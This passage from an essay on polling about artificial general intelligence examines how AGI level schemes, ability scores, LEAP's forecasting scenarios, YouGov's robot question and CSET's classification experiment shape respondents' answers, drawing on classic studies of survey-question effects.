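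A pollster would have to change the labels, because the scheme calls level 1 "Emerging AGI" and level 2 "Competent AGI". Someone who thinks a chatbot is slightly better than an unskilled person would have to choose an answer with "AGI" in it, and a careless headline writer could then count her among the people who believe AGI already exists.

The scheme also rates uneven systems in a way that respondents might not expect. A system's level is the highest one it reaches on most tasks. If "most" means more than half, a system at the 95th percentile on 45% of tasks and at an unskilled person's level on the rest is only at level 1. One that matches the median skilled adult on 55% of tasks and fails at all the others is at level 2. Many people would probably rank them the other way round. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model, and a poll could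 similarly ask about several kinds of work separately.

The other scheme gives a score instead of a level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by the standard that Halperin used, the abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a leading theory of human cognition. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

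| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

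The profile is more informative than the total. A system that scored 5.7% out of a possible 10% in every ability would match GPT-5's total of 57%, but it would lack GPT-5's strength in mathematics and would be able to learn from experience, which GPT-5 could not. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, but many people would think it was further from AGI than that number implies. The total also depends on Hendrycks and colleagues' choice to weight the ten abilities equally.

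None of the surveys described here based its answer options on either scheme. A poll could ask respondents to rate AI from 0 to 10 on each of the ten abilities, but that would take ten questions, and few people have a view on abilities such as machines' auditory processing. A single question about how far AI has come towards AGI, from 0 to 100%, would be easier to answer but harder to interpret. One person might answer 57% because she thinks AI has just over half of the necessary abilities, and another because she thinks there is a 57% chance that AGI already exists.

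### What respondents infer from the options

People use the answer options to work out what the question means and what a normal answer would be. In the standard demonstration, a 1985 experiment, Norbert Schwarz, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and colleagues asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. Some chose from a scale of mostly short times, and the others from one of mostly long times.

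| Scale with short times | Share | Scale with long times | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7% | Up to 2½ hours | 63% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 18% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26% | 3 to 3½ hours | 8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 15% | 3½ to 4 hours | 5% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 18% | 4 to 4½ hours | 2% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16% | More than 4½ hours | 0% |

In the first group, 16% said they watched more than 2½ hours, compared with 38% of the second. Both scales covered every possible answer, so no one had to give a false one. But few people know exactly how much television they watch. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was typical and the ends unusual, and then placed themselves accordingly.

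The numbers attached to a scale can have a similar effect. In a study published in 1991, Schwarz and other colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale was numbered from 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the lowest six points, compared with only 13% when it was numbered from −5 to 5. People apparently took a lowest point of 0 to mean a lack of success and a lowest point of −5 to mean outright failure.

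Opinions about AI are probably at least as easy to influence as people's reports of how they spend their evenings, since most people have a vaguer idea of how an AI system compares with skilled adults. If a scale has four levels above the average adult and one below, someone who is unsure may choose the middle and so rate AI above the average adult. If it has four levels below and one above, choosing the middle would rate AI below the average adult. People with firm views should be affected less.

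### Middle options and forced choices

In YouGov's comparison of AI with the average person, 33% of Americans said AI was better at thinking, and 25% chose the middle option, that the two think about equally well. AGI usually means abilities at or above a human standard, so the middle answer meets that standard here, whereas on many subjects it would be neutral. By that reading, 58% thought AI had at least matched the average person at thinking.

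Without the middle option, those 25% would have had to choose between "better" and "worse" or decline to answer. The share saying "better" could then have been anything from 33% to 58% without anyone changing their opinion. Schuman and Presser found that offering a middle position typically raised the share of people choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points, while the balance between the two sides mostly stayed the same. The balance did change in Greenberg and Harris's experiment on defence spending, so a pollster can't assume it will hold.

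Asking people to choose between two stated positions can also reduce the bias toward agreeing. Schuman and Presser asked some Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked others whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. When the question named both and asked which was more to blame, 46% chose individuals. Many people had evidently agreed with whichever statement they heard. "AGI has arrived: do you agree or disagree?" carries the same risk. "Has AGI arrived, or is it still to come?" reduces it, but also needs an option for people who think AGI is impossible.

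### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

The choice of levels also caused an argument over LEAP's question about AI progress, in which panellists forecast how their colleagues would describe AI at the end of 2030. The survey offered three scenarios and specified that AI must be able to do the things described about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone used it for them. Murphy and colleagues print the full descriptions, from which these examples come:

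| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
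| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario described AGI or something close to it, which left no option for people who expected less. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly. As evidence that the slow scenario was demanding, Bouchard later pointed out that Metaculus forecasters, whom Bouchard considers optimistic about AI, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

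Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes should choose "slow". He added that a longer list of scenarios would tire respondents, and that the question was not meant to capture extreme outcomes. Some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario in 2025.

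The range of options can influence answers even when everyone has a logically suitable one, as Murphy rightly says they did here. It influenced the Germans who could choose "up to 2½ hours" of television, and they all had a suitable answer too. If LEAP's panellists took the lowest scenario as a sign of what a pessimist would expect, some may have raised their forecasts, though nobody knows how many. The effect could be small, because the panellists are experts who spend much of an hour on each survey.

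Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute behind the survey, thought the results counted against a large effect. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow", so most respondents did not seem to find the slow scenario wildly ambitious as a lower limit. Bouchard answered that one version of a question can't show how another version would have turned out. That seems correct, because a low figure for "slow" could mean that panellists expected fast progress or that the options had pushed them towards that answer.

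A test of whether the available options affect forecasts would need a fourth scenario. Suppose 30% of experts choose "slow" when it is the lowest of three scenarios, and another random group can also choose "progress stalls". If the extra option doesn't affect anyone's forecast, about 30% of the second group should choose either "slow" or "progress stalls". A larger share would suggest that the original three options had led some experts to forecast faster progress than they otherwise would have.

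The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four classes of scenario for 2030 from the OECD. In the lowest, "Progress stalls", AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but it is still unreliable and depends heavily on human help. The OECD considers all four classes plausible.

Without an option for almost no progress, the lowest level combines people who disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 study, economists on average gave moderate and rapid progress a combined chance of 61.4%. The remaining 38.6% covers both a world that matches the slow scenario and one in which AI hardly improves after 2025. These two worlds could call for quite different policies.

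Another commenter, Toby Crisford, found it hard to believe that anyone thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. He suggested describing slow progress as no significant improvement on 2025, and asking separately what AI could do at the time. With the existing wording, a panellist could choose "slow" either because they expected steady improvement up to that level or because they thought AI was already there and would stop improving. Murphy said the team had tested versions with a section on current abilities, but that longer surveys have drawbacks too.

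The scenarios also combine abilities that may not advance together. The mathematical proofs of 2026 look more like the research in the rapid scenario than the research in the slow one. If household robots take as long as Metaculus forecasters expected, a panellist in 2030 could see mathematics match the rapid scenario while household robotics falls short of even the slow one. She may well choose "moderate", although it describes neither mathematics nor robotics.

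LEAP has a second graded question with a much lower bottom level. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, to rate AI's effect on society by 2040. Level 5 is a "technology of the month", such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists give a probability for each level, so they don't have to pick just one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the average expert gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The average expert therefore gave a 70% chance that AI will be at least a technology of the century, and 35% that it will be at least a technology of the millennium (level 9).

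Among experts who answered the question in summer 2025 and again later, the share who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%, while the average level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. But the scale measures impact, so a very capable AI could rank low if regulators kept it out of most workplaces.

### YouGov's question about robots

LEAP's lowest option assumes a good deal of future progress. One of YouGov's regular questions to Americans has an option for people who think machines have already passed us. Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) lists the options. Since January 2021, YouGov has asked between 1,001 and 1,085 adults about twice a year which statement they most agree with. In shortened form, the choices are:

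- Most robots are already more intelligent than people.
- Robots will be able to overtake people in future.
- Robots will never be able to overtake people.
- None of these.
- Don't know.

Listing the first statement may suggest to respondents that it is reasonable, so someone who had never considered the idea might choose it more readily than she would volunteer it. On the other hand, "most robots" is an odd threshold. Someone who thinks one advanced AI system is cleverer than any human, but that vacuum cleaners and factory arms are not, can't accurately choose the first statement. The second is true in her view but leaves out her belief about the advanced system, and "None of these" groups her with people who reject the question. The list also has no option for robots about as intelligent as humans, which many definitions would count as AGI.

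A poll's headline figure can depend heavily on which answers it combines. In an undated YouGov poll in Britain, 21% of respondents said robots had already overtaken human intelligence, 38% said they would in time, and 20% doubted that they ever would. YouGov described a majority as convinced that robots had surpassed humans or soon would. The first two groups do add up to a majority, at 59%, but only 21% thought robots had already surpassed humans, and "in time" doesn't necessarily mean soon.

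### Can ordinary people place AI systems on a scale?

An experiment at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested whether non-experts could use levels at all. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, recruited 361 Americans on Mechanical Turk. They read short descriptions of AI systems, including a missile defence system and a program that plays the board game Go, and classified them 1,831 times in total. Each person used one of four frameworks:

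| Framework | Levels of autonomy | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | Impact: high, medium, low |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Impact: high, medium, low |
| C | Action, decision, perception | Impact: high, medium, low |
| D | High, medium, low, none | Eight more, including impact, industry and type of data |

Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of people gave a system the same level, and accurate if at least 65% gave it the level experts had chosen. With Framework C, 44% of the ratings were both. Framework D had a higher consistency rate, 51%, but that figure included easier items, such as the industry a system was used in. For autonomy and impact alone, its rate was 43%.

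Individual respondents matched the experts on 51% of their ratings. They did better on impact than on autonomy; with Framework C, the averages were 73% for impact and 48% for autonomy. It is easier to imagine what happens if a missile defence system fails than to work out from a short description how much it does without human help. People who said they knew a lot about AI were no more accurate than the rest.

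Aiken concludes that descriptive labels such as "action" and "decision" work better than "high" and "medium". The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because Framework A ran in September 2020 and the others ran in December with new respondents, so assignment to frameworks was random only within each round. Framework A also had longer definitions and an extra level.

Frameworks B and C are a fairer comparison because they were tested at the same time. In the questionnaire for CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, both define each level the same way and differ only in the names of the autonomy levels. Individual accuracy was similar with the two frameworks. C produced more consistent ratings, but mainly for impact, where the labels were identical. With about 60 people per framework, that difference could easily be due to chance.

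Better evidence supports giving respondents a summary table of the levels. In the first round, a random half of the people using Framework A could consult one while answering, and their ratings were more consistent and accurate than the other half's.

However, more detailed scales can lead respondents to give up. The OECD (2022) reported that, in tests of the longer framework on which D was based, 48% of the incomplete responses came from people who gave up after reading it, compared with 10% for the shorter alternatives. People who finish a long scale may be unusually patient, so their answers can make it look easier to use than it is.

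People can agree on a level without understanding it as the designers intended. For a program that predicts harmful interactions between drugs, 76% of Framework D's users chose medium autonomy, while the experts had chosen low. The public may have had the better case, because Framework A, which had the same four labels, defined medium autonomy as making predictions for a person to act on, and the program's predictions went to scientists for review. Aiken treats accuracy as the weaker measure because the experts did not always agree.

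A poll using DeepMind's levels would be harder to answer than CSET's. CSET's respondents had a description of each system in front of them, whereas most people asked about "AI" have to rely on memory. Respondents would also need to know how the 90th percentile of skilled adults performs across most kinds of office work, and hardly anyone knows that. Levels that people can picture would probably work better, such as "can do a new accountant's work if someone checks it" and "can do an experienced accountant's work unchecked". Respondents could still be wrong about what AI can do, but they would have a similar idea of what each level meant.
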